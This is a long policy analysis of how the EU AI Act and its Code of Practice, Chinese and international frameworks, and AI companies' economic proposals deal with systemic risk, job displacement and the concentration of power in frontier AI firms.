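| Prohibited practices | Uses the EU considers unacceptable, such as making sexual deepfakes of people without their consent | Stop them |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI inside products such as medical devices | Manage risks, keep records and logs, and allow human oversight |
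| Transparency | Uses such as generating synthetic images, audio, video and text | Mark or disclose the AI's involvement |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most advanced models | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |

"Systemic risk" serves the same purpose here as "catastrophic risk" in US laws, but it is much broader. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Act's definition. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on a model.

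The definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives harmful discrimination and disinformation "at scale" as examples, alongside weapons development and loss of control. But the words "specific to" exclude many risks. If a hiring tool discriminates and a five-year-old model would have discriminated just as badly, the risk does not come from frontier capabilities, so the Act leaves it to the high-risk tier, which applies whatever model the employer uses.

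Regulators also need to know which models the rules cover. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official copy of the amended text, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, whereas under the FRONTIER Act US officials could raise their threshold but not lower it.

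### What the Code of Practice does with a long list of risks

The Act doesn't explain in detail how a company should assess systemic risk, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice. Companies may sign it as a way of showing that they comply, though following it is not conclusive proof. Samwald and colleagues specify four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

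- **Weapons:** the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

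The first three resemble the pathways in US laws, without the body count. Manipulation is the main addition.

An appendix also gives more than a dozen examples of other risks, including risks to economic security and concentration of power. These examples create only a weak duty. A signatory must draw on them when it lists risks that might be systemic. It then decides which risks are systemic by analysing characteristics such as how fast the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it. If it decides that job loss is systemic, it must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, just as it would for a biological weapon. If it decides that job loss is not systemic, it has no further duty to analyse or reduce that risk.

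This leaves the company to decide first whether its own power is a problem, and it would often have a respectable argument that it isn't. Suppose a developer dominates its market because it signed exclusive contracts for chips. That may be a serious danger, but it doesn't arise from anything the model can do, so it probably fails the "specific to" test. Mass job loss is more likely to pass because it could depend directly on what the newest models can do.

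A company can also get through the first stage quickly. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for developers, mentions both economic security and concentration of power in a single sentence listing examples to review. But regulators have some influence, because signatories must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. If the office published strong evidence that frontier models threatened jobs, a company would find it harder to leave the risk off its list.

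Two influence campaigns show how the Code might work in practice. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

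Neither campaign comes close to a catastrophe in the American sense, since OpenAI reported no deaths and no damaged property. Both belong to the general problem the Code calls harmful manipulation, so a signatory would have to consider such operations in its risk assessment. But it isn't clear that either needed a frontier model. A much weaker model could write passable articles and comments, and the front organisation and false identities are old tricks. The Code is better suited to a model that persuades people far more effectively than earlier ones. For campaigns like these, it probably matters more that companies look for them, ban the accounts and warn the platforms involved.

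### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and added

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its largest change was to give companies more time to comply. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that employers, schools and lenders use, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The postponed duties include risk management, logging, human oversight and checks that a system meets the legal requirements.

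If hiring software unfairly rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant will therefore have to rely on discrimination and data protection law. Those laws may well provide a remedy, but the software's supplier will not yet have to keep the records that would make the case easier to prove.

The Omnibus also added protections by prohibiting AI practices involving non-consensual intimate material, including sexual deepfakes, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new prohibitions took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Such material is a clear case of diffuse harm, since each image injures one person.

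Another change helps companies look for bias. To find out whether software treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need to know people's ethnicity, but European privacy law normally restricts processing that data. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for some of this processing and gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that transparency duties have mostly applied since August 2, 2026, although providers of existing content generators had until December to comply with the rules on synthetic content.

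### How China and the International AI Safety Report group the same harms

Chinese policy documents also cover diffuse harms but organise them differently. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, divides risks by source. "Inherent" risks arise from flaws in models, data and computing infrastructure, and include biased algorithms. "Application" risks arise when people use AI, and include cyberattacks. "Derivative" risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, as well as the possibility that AI escapes human control.

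The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its "systemic risks" are broad social effects, such as effects on employment, whereas EU law uses the term differently. Qiao and colleagues instead sort risks by their impact, into misuse and crime, damage to public information, failures in critical systems, effects on society and thinking, and catastrophe. The table shows which categories three harms fall into.

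| | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Specified risk | Specified risk | Not specified, though economic security is an example to consider |
| TC260's framework | Application risk | Derivative risk | Derivative risk |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
| Qiao and colleagues | Misuse and crime | Catastrophic and existential risk | Social and structural risk |

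All four include job loss somewhere, so the narrow American definition reflects a choice about what to regulate, not a consensus about the risks. Still, listing a risk may have little legal effect. 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from China's state broadcaster, describes the Chinese framework as guidance, not binding law. In it, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that regulators can still use the framework to judge companies, and that version 2.0 added attention to employment and ethics.

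Lists of risks also reflect the interests of the people who write them. TC260 counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk, which no US frontier bill does. It also describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

### Whether a broad list leaves regulators without priorities

The main practical objection is that a regulator responsible for everything may do nothing well. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the European Code, includes a statement from the chapter's chairs that raises a version of this worry. They said they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update that threshold and limit enforcement to risks specific to the frontier, and they recommended enlarging the AI Office's safety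 unit to 100 people.

Even a unit that size would struggle with a long list of risks. If 200 models qualified and each came with full assessments of 16 risks, its staff would have to review 3,200 assessments. Many of these would concern harms much harder to define than a death. The Institute for Law & AI notes that researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible with one another. It also notes that US federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because their breadth could chill legitimate speech such as satire. A regulator with a broad mandate would constantly have to make such contested decisions, and could use its discretion to pursue whichever company the government disliked.

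Supporters of broader rules reply that a law can cover many harms without treating them all alike. Qiao and colleagues propose setting priorities by urgency and potential consequences. Fraud spreads quickly but each case is fairly contained, so it needs a fast response. Effects on employment build slowly and need monitoring. A capability that could cause irreversible harm needs testing before release. Different bodies can also handle different harms. An employment regulator can investigate hiring software without expertise in virology, while a specialist AI office examines the few models that might help someone make a virus.

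I find this reply mostly convincing as a matter of design.

Legislators can still fund one tier of a tiered law before another, or delay when one takes effect. The Omnibus postponed the rules on AI in hiring and credit by 16 months, but none of the new dates that AKOS lists concerns the duties for models with systemic risk. In practice, Europe's priorities have so far been closer to the narrow view than the text of its law is.

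## The case for treating economic disruption as a goal of AI policy

European developers can decide for themselves whether job loss is a systemic risk, and the US definitions of catastrophe exclude it. People who want AI policy to address economic disruption think these laws overlook a harm that could affect more households than any attack, even if no one misuses a model or loses control of one.

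Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Earlier machines took over particular kinds of work, and people moved to work the machines could not do. Amodei argues that AI may be a more general substitute for human thinking and may change the economy much faster. If models learn bookkeeping, contract review and customer support within the same two years, a bookkeeper who loses their job gains little by retraining for either of the other two.

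Amodei also worries about who would receive the gains. Governments usually treat growth as fragile and accept some inequality to protect it. Powerful AI could make growth easy by speeding up science and helping to build better AI, while reducing demand for the work most people live on. The economy might then get stuck in what Amodei calls a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality" setting. Gina Raimondo, a former US Commerce Secretary, told Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, that unemployment could rise far enough to destabilise American democracy.

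Governments had employment policies long before AI, so supporters also need to explain why AI policy should address economic disruption. Anthropic (2026) gives two reasons in its *Economic Policy Framework*. AI developers hold data on how people use their models at work, which governments need and mostly lack. And if jobs disappear faster than the economy can adapt, a company that slows down alone will lose business to its competitors, so only a rule that applies to all of them would work.

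### Why AI might resemble earlier automation

About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Machines took over much of the work, but the country did not end up with permanent mass unemployment. Cheaper food left people with more money for other things, and growing industries hired the farmers' children. Economists who expect AI to follow this pattern think that it will automate some tasks in a job and make the remaining ones more valuable, that businesses will invent new tasks for people, and that companies will take years to reorganise around the technology.

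*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud et al., 2026), a McKinsey report, estimates that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, and that growing jobs could pay more on average. *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026) cites a 2025 International Labour Organization study, which found that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI. The study concluded that AI was more likely to change jobs than to replace them outright. Anthropic's framework cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast of only modest growth from AI.

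The farming precedent is less reassuring about speed, because agriculture's share of employment fell by less than 0.4 percentage points a year on average. That was slow enough for much of the change to happen as one generation replaced another. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs in five years, the pace would be 2 points a year. Even in Ramírez and colleagues' forecast, about 11 million workers change occupation, with a range of 6 to 16 million. Only one in seven of those workers could move with little or no retraining, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential.

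Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* models how AI might affect growth and jobs under different assumptions. In its middle scenario, US output in 2030 is 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI, and employment in cognitive occupations is 3.9% lower than in mid-2026. Unemployment reaches 4.6%, compared with 3.8% without AI. Steep job losses appear only in the most extreme scenario.

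Much of the disagreement is about whether people or AI will do the new tasks that economic growth creates. When tractors replaced ploughmen, their sons could find jobs in car factories because a tractor couldn't do that work. If AI can learn a new office task as soon as a company invents it, growth may mostly create work for AI rather than the jobs for people it created in the past.

### What the labour market shows so far

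One widely reported estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit that Raimondo co-founded and whose partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Its researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report that the trend predicts about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual number of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall of 1.5 million jobs mostly to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

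This comparison cannot show that AI is the cause. Anything that slowed white-collar hiring after 2019 would produce the same gap, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The estimate is also very sensitive to the earlier trend. If trend growth in white-collar employment had been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year lower since 2019, the whole gap would disappear.

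A better test compares jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, using payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss.

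A general slowdown would affect both groups of young workers, so the payroll study counters the most obvious objection to the 1.5 million figure, that such a slowdown explains it. Interest rates could still matter if exposed industries were more sensitive to them. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that rates affect overall employment but do not seem to explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately.

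*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) checked the finding against a monthly household survey. If employers had stopped hiring beginners, fewer young people without jobs should be moving into the most exposed fifth of occupations. The rate at which they did so barely changed relative to the rate for workers aged 30 to 49. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than a quarter, so the survey neither confirms nor refutes a collapse in hiring.

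*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that for new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the loss in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. The unemployment rate doesn't capture that part because those graduates have jobs.

AI could also hold down pay without reducing employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the most exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest for low-paid workers and absent for top earners. This is weaker evidence than the payroll study, because pay for low-wage workers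 had risen unusually fast after the pandemic and might have slowed even without AI.

There is a fairly good case that AI has made it harder to start a career in exposed occupations. There is much less evidence that it has reduced employment in general, and national statistics do not yet show hypergrowth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of growth in output per hour over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The revised release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), raised it to 2.4%, barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures vary a lot.

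The labour share, the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, was 52.7% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Productivity rose faster over the year than real hourly compensation, which grew only 0.7%. This fits the worry about growth and inequality, but most of the decline came before generative AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr as saying that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began falling in 2001. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which was 49.6%. 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

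### When the proposed policies would start

Anthropic's framework ties its policies to the US unemployment rate. Some policies would start now, at roughly 5% unemployment, others at about 10%, and the most radical only if the rate exceeded its historical peaks. The rate was 4.3% when the company published the framework in June, according to Fortune (2026). The table shows when Anthropic would use or consider each policy.

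| Policy | Main purpose | Unemployment level | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better statistics and reporting | Measure disruption | Any | Government, with reporting costs for companies |
| Tax credits for retaining workers | Slow displacement | About 5% | Government |
| Wage insurance | Compensate workers | About 5% | Government |
| Capital accounts | Share gains | About 5% | Government, possibly with shares from AI companies |
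| Longer unemployment insurance | Compensate workers | About 10% | Government |
| Rules on the pace of displacement | Slow displacement | About 10% | Employers, or government if it uses subsidies |
| New taxes on capital or AI use | Raise revenue | Above historical peaks | Investors, AI companies or their customers |
| Public wealth fund | Share gains | Above historical peaks | Depends on how government acquires the assets |
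| Basic income | Compensate everyone | Above historical peaks | Taxpayers |

The unemployment rate is familiar and published monthly, but it can fall because people stop looking for work. Suppose 5 people in a workforce of 100 are looking for jobs and 3 of them give up. The official rate falls from 5% to about 2%, although nobody has found work. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income as well, but it doesn't say what level of any of them should trigger a response. In its middle scenario for 2030, unemployment is below 5% despite a substantial loss of cognitive jobs.

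### Better statistics and layoff notices

The most detailed measurement proposals are in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a title on the workforce, which their later FRONTIER Act left out. The Labor Department would select at least 15 AI-sensitive occupations, track how workers move between jobs, and publish employment forecasts for the next two, four and eight years. It would also keep a public record of how accurate the forecasts were. Federal surveys would include more questions about AI, and a new research hub would analyse the results.

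US law already requires employers to give 60 days' notice of certain mass layoffs. Under the draft, if AI was a "substantial factor", the notice would also have to say so, describe the AI, estimate the percentage of job losses it caused and list any efforts to retrain workers first. This would produce information that nobody now collects consistently. But employers would decide for themselves how far AI was responsible. A company afraid of bad publicity might blame weak sales, while one hoping to impress investors might exaggerate AI's role.

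Layoff notices would also miss the graduates described in the best evidence so far, because a company that stops recruiting them does not lay anyone off. The draft's surveys and job-flow statistics would be more useful for finding them. AI developers could help by showing which occupations use their models, but the draft would make sharing this data voluntary. Anthropic goes further and supports reporting requirements for AI companies, including itself.

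### Slowing displacement

Retention tax credits would pay employers to keep workers whose tasks they automate. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company would receive a credit over several years if it moved those workers into substantially different roles. It is hard to pay only for jobs that would otherwise have disappeared. Suppose a company with 100 clerks plans to keep 80 of them, and a credit of $10,000 a year per worker persuades it to keep 90. The government then pays $900,000 a year to save 10 jobs, or $90,000 per job. Anthropic acknowledges that retention incentives can prop up unproductive companies and attract fraud.

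At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to manage how fast companies replace workers. These would apply to every company, so that none could gain by moving first. Unlike proposals to pause AI, they would restrict employers' use of models rather than their development. Anthropic doesn't specify a limit. A rule might cap the proportion of staff that an employer can replace in a year, but officials would have to distinguish automation from ordinary restructuring, and a new company that automated from the start would have an advantage over an established one.

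OpenAI has proposed pilots of a four-day working week with no loss of pay, according to The Decoder. A shorter week could turn higher productivity into free time instead of fewer jobs. But employees who work four days for five days' pay must produce 25% more per hour to keep the employer's labour cost per unit the same. With productivity growing at 2.4% a year, that would take more than nine years. The pilots make most sense in workplaces where AI has already raised productivity by an unusually large amount.

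Slowing the displacement of workers gives them time to retrain or retire, and gives new industries time to hire. But it also makes customers wait longer for cheaper services, and it could become harmful if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Anthropic warns that some policies suited to a temporary shock could then make things worse by tying people's income more closely to jobs, and it would expect them to be phased out.

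### Compensating workers who lose income

Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. Anthropic would limit the amount and duration but does not say what share of the lost pay the government should cover. Suppose the government covers half for two years, up to $10,000 a year. An accounts clerk who goes from a $60,000 job to a $44,000 one would receive $8,000 a year, bringing the clerk's income to $52,000. A lawyer whose pay falls from $160,000 to $80,000 would receive only the $10,000 maximum, so a cap that works well for clerks may do little for professionals.

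The payments encourage people to accept a new job sooner, which can recover some or all of the cost. Suppose the clerk would otherwise collect $500 a week in unemployment benefits, and pays 20% tax once back at work. Each week of earlier employment saves the government about $670, so the $16,000 subsidy pays for itself if the clerk starts work 24 weeks sooner. The government loses money on anyone who would have taken the same job anyway. Anthropic cites US evidence that wage insurance has covered its costs, but says studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

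Unemployment insurance helps people who have not found another job. The US already extends benefits when unemployment is high, but Anthropic says the extensions can come late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states at around 10% unemployment. Many states would first need better computer systems, since old ones struggled with the volume of claims during the pandemic.

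These programmes mostly help people who have already had a job. A graduate who has never been hired has no previous wage to insure and usually can't claim unemployment benefits. Anthropic's "basic needs relief" would make monthly payments to such people after a documented search for work, and to workers who had exhausted their benefits. But the company would offer it only if unemployment reached roughly 10%, so it would not help the young workers in today's evidence. At the first level, graduates would rely mainly on training grants and capital accounts.

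Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, would prioritize creating jobs over giving people cash. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create work in caregiving, education and public services. People would keep their income and their bargaining power, since workers can demand better pay when employers compete for them. Anthropic proposes similar public investment, but only for the highest level of disruption it considers.

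The Great American AI Act draft would not create new payments to displaced workers. It would give the Labor Department a year to study an adjustment programme, drawing on past assistance for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The study would cover eligibility and cost, which are hard to settle if workers must prove that AI caused their job loss.

### Taxing and sharing the gains

With a universal basic income, governments wouldn't have to determine who lost a job to AI, but paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's annual output. Anthropic lists it only as a possible response to unprecedented unemployment, in which case AI might also have made the economy much larger.

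Growth would not automatically provide the money, because the US taxes labour more heavily than capital. Suppose an economy produces $100 of income, with $60 going to workers, who pay 25% tax, and $40 to owners, who pay 15%. The government collects $21. If AI raises total income to $120 but cuts the workers' share to 40%, the government collects $22.80. Income has grown by 20% but tax revenue by only about 9%, just as more people need support.

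Both companies have suggested changing what governments tax. Anthropic's candidates for its highest level include higher capital gains taxes, broad consumption taxes, and levies on AI use, measured by computing power, revenue or the number of tokens a model processes. OpenAI's plan, according to a summary by Corsummit, would shift taxes from labour income and payrolls towards corporate income, capital gains and automated labour. Outside the industry, elected officials and candidates have championed some of the proposals under debate, which range from better unemployment insurance to taxes on tokens, according to Brookings, a think tank.

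A capital gains tax takes part of investors' profits whether or not their companies have replaced anyone, while a tax on automation makes replacing workers more expensive, so it slows displacement as well as raising money. It raises less money the more automation it prevents. A tax on tokens is also poorly targeted, since a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses would pay the same rate as a call centre that uses it to replace its staff.

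Anthropic seems to have become more cautious about such taxes. An earlier list of its policy ideas, which it did not present as its own positions, suggested considering automation taxes under moderate disruption. The June framework mentions levies on AI use only for the highest level of disruption, and says the company is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that level.

Governments could instead give the public a share of AI's profits through ownership. OpenAI's plan centres on a public wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, that would invest in AI firms and other businesses and give every citizen a stake. The fund would need to be enormous to replace lost wages. If it paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need about $8.5 trillion to give every American $1,000 a year. It would also leave open who controls the AI companies, because citizens could receive dividends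 without having a say in what the companies do.

Anthropic's proposed capital accounts would give people individual savings instead of a share in a common fund. The federal government already provides accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, let people withdraw money for retraining or relocation, and allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies. Those shares might gain the most value if AI hurts workers badly, so they would act somewhat like insurance.

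Anthropic wants to start the accounts now because they take time to grow. At a 7% annual return, a $5,000 deposit would be worth about $38,000 after 30 years but only $7,000 after five. For someone who earned $60,000 a year, $7,000 is less than two months' pay.

### The missing numbers and duties

Critics have treated OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals as public relations as much as policy. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, argues that OpenAI's paper presents the company as a responsible steward while it faces stronger competition and an upcoming stock market listing. Gizmodo said Anthropic had only "a concept of a plan" for mass unemployment.

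The complaint about lack of detail is fair. Anthropic's framework gives no replacement rate for wage insurance, no tax rates and no limit on the pace of layoffs, so a legislator could not estimate what it would cost the government or Anthropic. By contrast, the company's safety framework from the same month specifies a compute threshold, revenue and spending tests, and reporting deadlines.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) anticipates criticism by calling its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and inviting others to challenge them or choose among them. The company has offered grants of up to $100,000 for related research. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* accepts that technology companies will serve their own interests, but argues that OpenAI's paper deserves attention because governments have produced nothing as comprehensive.

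Anthropic says it will pay its "fair share" and is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. It has also committed $200 million to research on economic policies and $150 million to an early-career fellowship programme, and says voluntary action is no substitute for government rules. Uncertainty about AI's economic effects is a good reason not to set a tax rate for an economy that may never exist, but a weaker reason to delay the wage insurance and retention credits that Anthropic wants the government to introduce now.

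## Power concentrated in AI companies

Sharing AI's profits with the public would not determine who controls the companies that earn them. Some people fear that a few companies, or a few people inside one, could end up making decisions that customers, employees and governments can no longer check. Anthropic's Dario Amodei points to the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases in which companies captured the state or began to act like one. He doubts that a society can safely entrust AI entirely to either companies or governments.

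Market power is the ability to raise prices, restrict access, or keep unhappy customers because they have nowhere else to go. A company can also have power over politics and public life, and it can have either kind of power without the other. A company with 90% of the market for AI kitchen design could overcharge a lot of people but would have almost no influence over an election. A company with a fifth of the chatbot market couldn't double its prices, but if its customers included the tax authority, the army and most newsrooms, a small change in how its models handled one political question could affect millions of people.

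Competition law is meant to deal with market power. Lobbying and election rules cover some forms of political influence, but no major competition authority can break up a company just for being too influential. The Institute for Law & AI lists concentration of power as a factor to weigh when designing any AI rule, not as one of the six harms a rule might target.

### How control could gather in a few firms

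Training a model costs a developer the same amount however many customers it has. If training costs $5 billion, a company with 100 million paying customers needs to recover $50 from each. A rival with an equally good model but only 10 million paying customers needs to recover $500 from each, so it has to charge more, accept losses or find investors willing to wait.

Few companies can supply computing on the scale frontier developers need, and some of them now own parts of those developers. Anthropic closed its public offering on November 20, selling about 1.1 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven companies bought shares privately at the same time, and that five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, and Google, which competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models, owns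 13.4%, but neither holding carries ordinary votes.

A supplier can have influence without votes. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its contracts set out when it can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that suppliers' having these rights does not show that any of them has used the rights to apply pressure.

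Exclusive contracts can also close off part of a market. If one cloud company has the sole right to sell a popular model, a hospital that wants the model may have to move its data to that company's cloud. A competitor then loses the hospital's business for reasons unrelated to its own service.

Usage data probably matters less. A company whose model handles millions of programming tasks a day can see which suggestions people keep or delete and train its next model accordingly. But many business customers forbid this, and a developer can also create practice tasks that don't require customers.

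AI companies could gain the most power from AI that speeds up their own research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) identifies "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's core business plan. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

Suppose two companies each make one unit of progress a month, and the leader is six units ahead. The leader then builds a model that makes its research 50% faster. Its rival reaches the same point six months later and gets the same boost. By then the leader has made nine more units of progress, so its lead has grown from six units to nine, although it is still only six months ahead. Further boosts would widen the gap in progress. The strength of this effect today remains very uncertain, even after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

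### What competition authorities can order

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained equity and, in some cases, consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. FTC staff warned that such deals could make computing and skilled staff harder for other developers to get, raise the cost of switching clouds, and give the partners sensitive information that nobody else could see. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and such a study cannot force a company to change a contract.

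Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed foundation models in 2023 and 2024 and found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six large technology companies. But when it examined particular deals, it often found that merger law did not allow it to act. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to review. A partnership can therefore deepen for years without the CMA being able to intervene.

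Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can designate a company as a "gatekeeper" for a service such as search, an operating system or cloud computing, whether or not a merger is involved. The company must then follow rules on sharing data, working with rival products and not favouring its own. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must share search data and give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. The following month, under ordinary antitrust law, the Commission told Meta that it intended to order temporary measures over the exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp.

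Apart from the cloud investigations, these actions mostly help AI companies reach people through another company's phones or messaging apps. General-purpose models are not on the Act's list of services, although a chatbot might qualify as a virtual assistant or a search engine. Britain has a similar regime, and the CMA's 2025 designation of Google in search covered AI-generated summaries but not the Gemini assistant.

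US courts have stronger powers but take longer to use them. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine and Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. The government brought the case in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. The judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and took into account that generative AI had brought new competition to search.

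| Instrument | What it can order | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| FTC study | Companies must hand over contracts and internal documents | Any change to what the companies are doing |
| Merger control | Companies must abandon, undo or modify a deal | Partnerships that stop short of the legal test, and growth without a deal |
| US monopoly law | A company must end exclusive contracts, share data or, rarely, sell a business | Dominance that a company won with a better product |
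| EU Digital Markets Act | A gatekeeper must open its service to rivals, or pay up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Services outside the Act's list |
| UK digital markets regime | A designated company must follow rules written for it | Activities the CMA has not designated |

A developer that built a far better model than anyone else's and used it only internally would probably break none of these rules.

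### Who could stop Anthropic

Competition law also does little to regulate who makes the decisions inside a company. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, two bodies share control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. On a seven-seat board, the trust fills four seats and the founders can decide the other three.

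Founder control is fairly common. Of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's version stands out because its founders need so little ownership to keep control. The co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Even after those donations, the share they hold jointly would keep its 50.1% of the votes.

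A majority of the founders who remain in the arrangement decides how to cast those votes. If they cannot agree, the votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. The arrangement ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders. If only three remain, two of them could control most of the general shareholder vote in a company that investors valued at well over $1 trillion.

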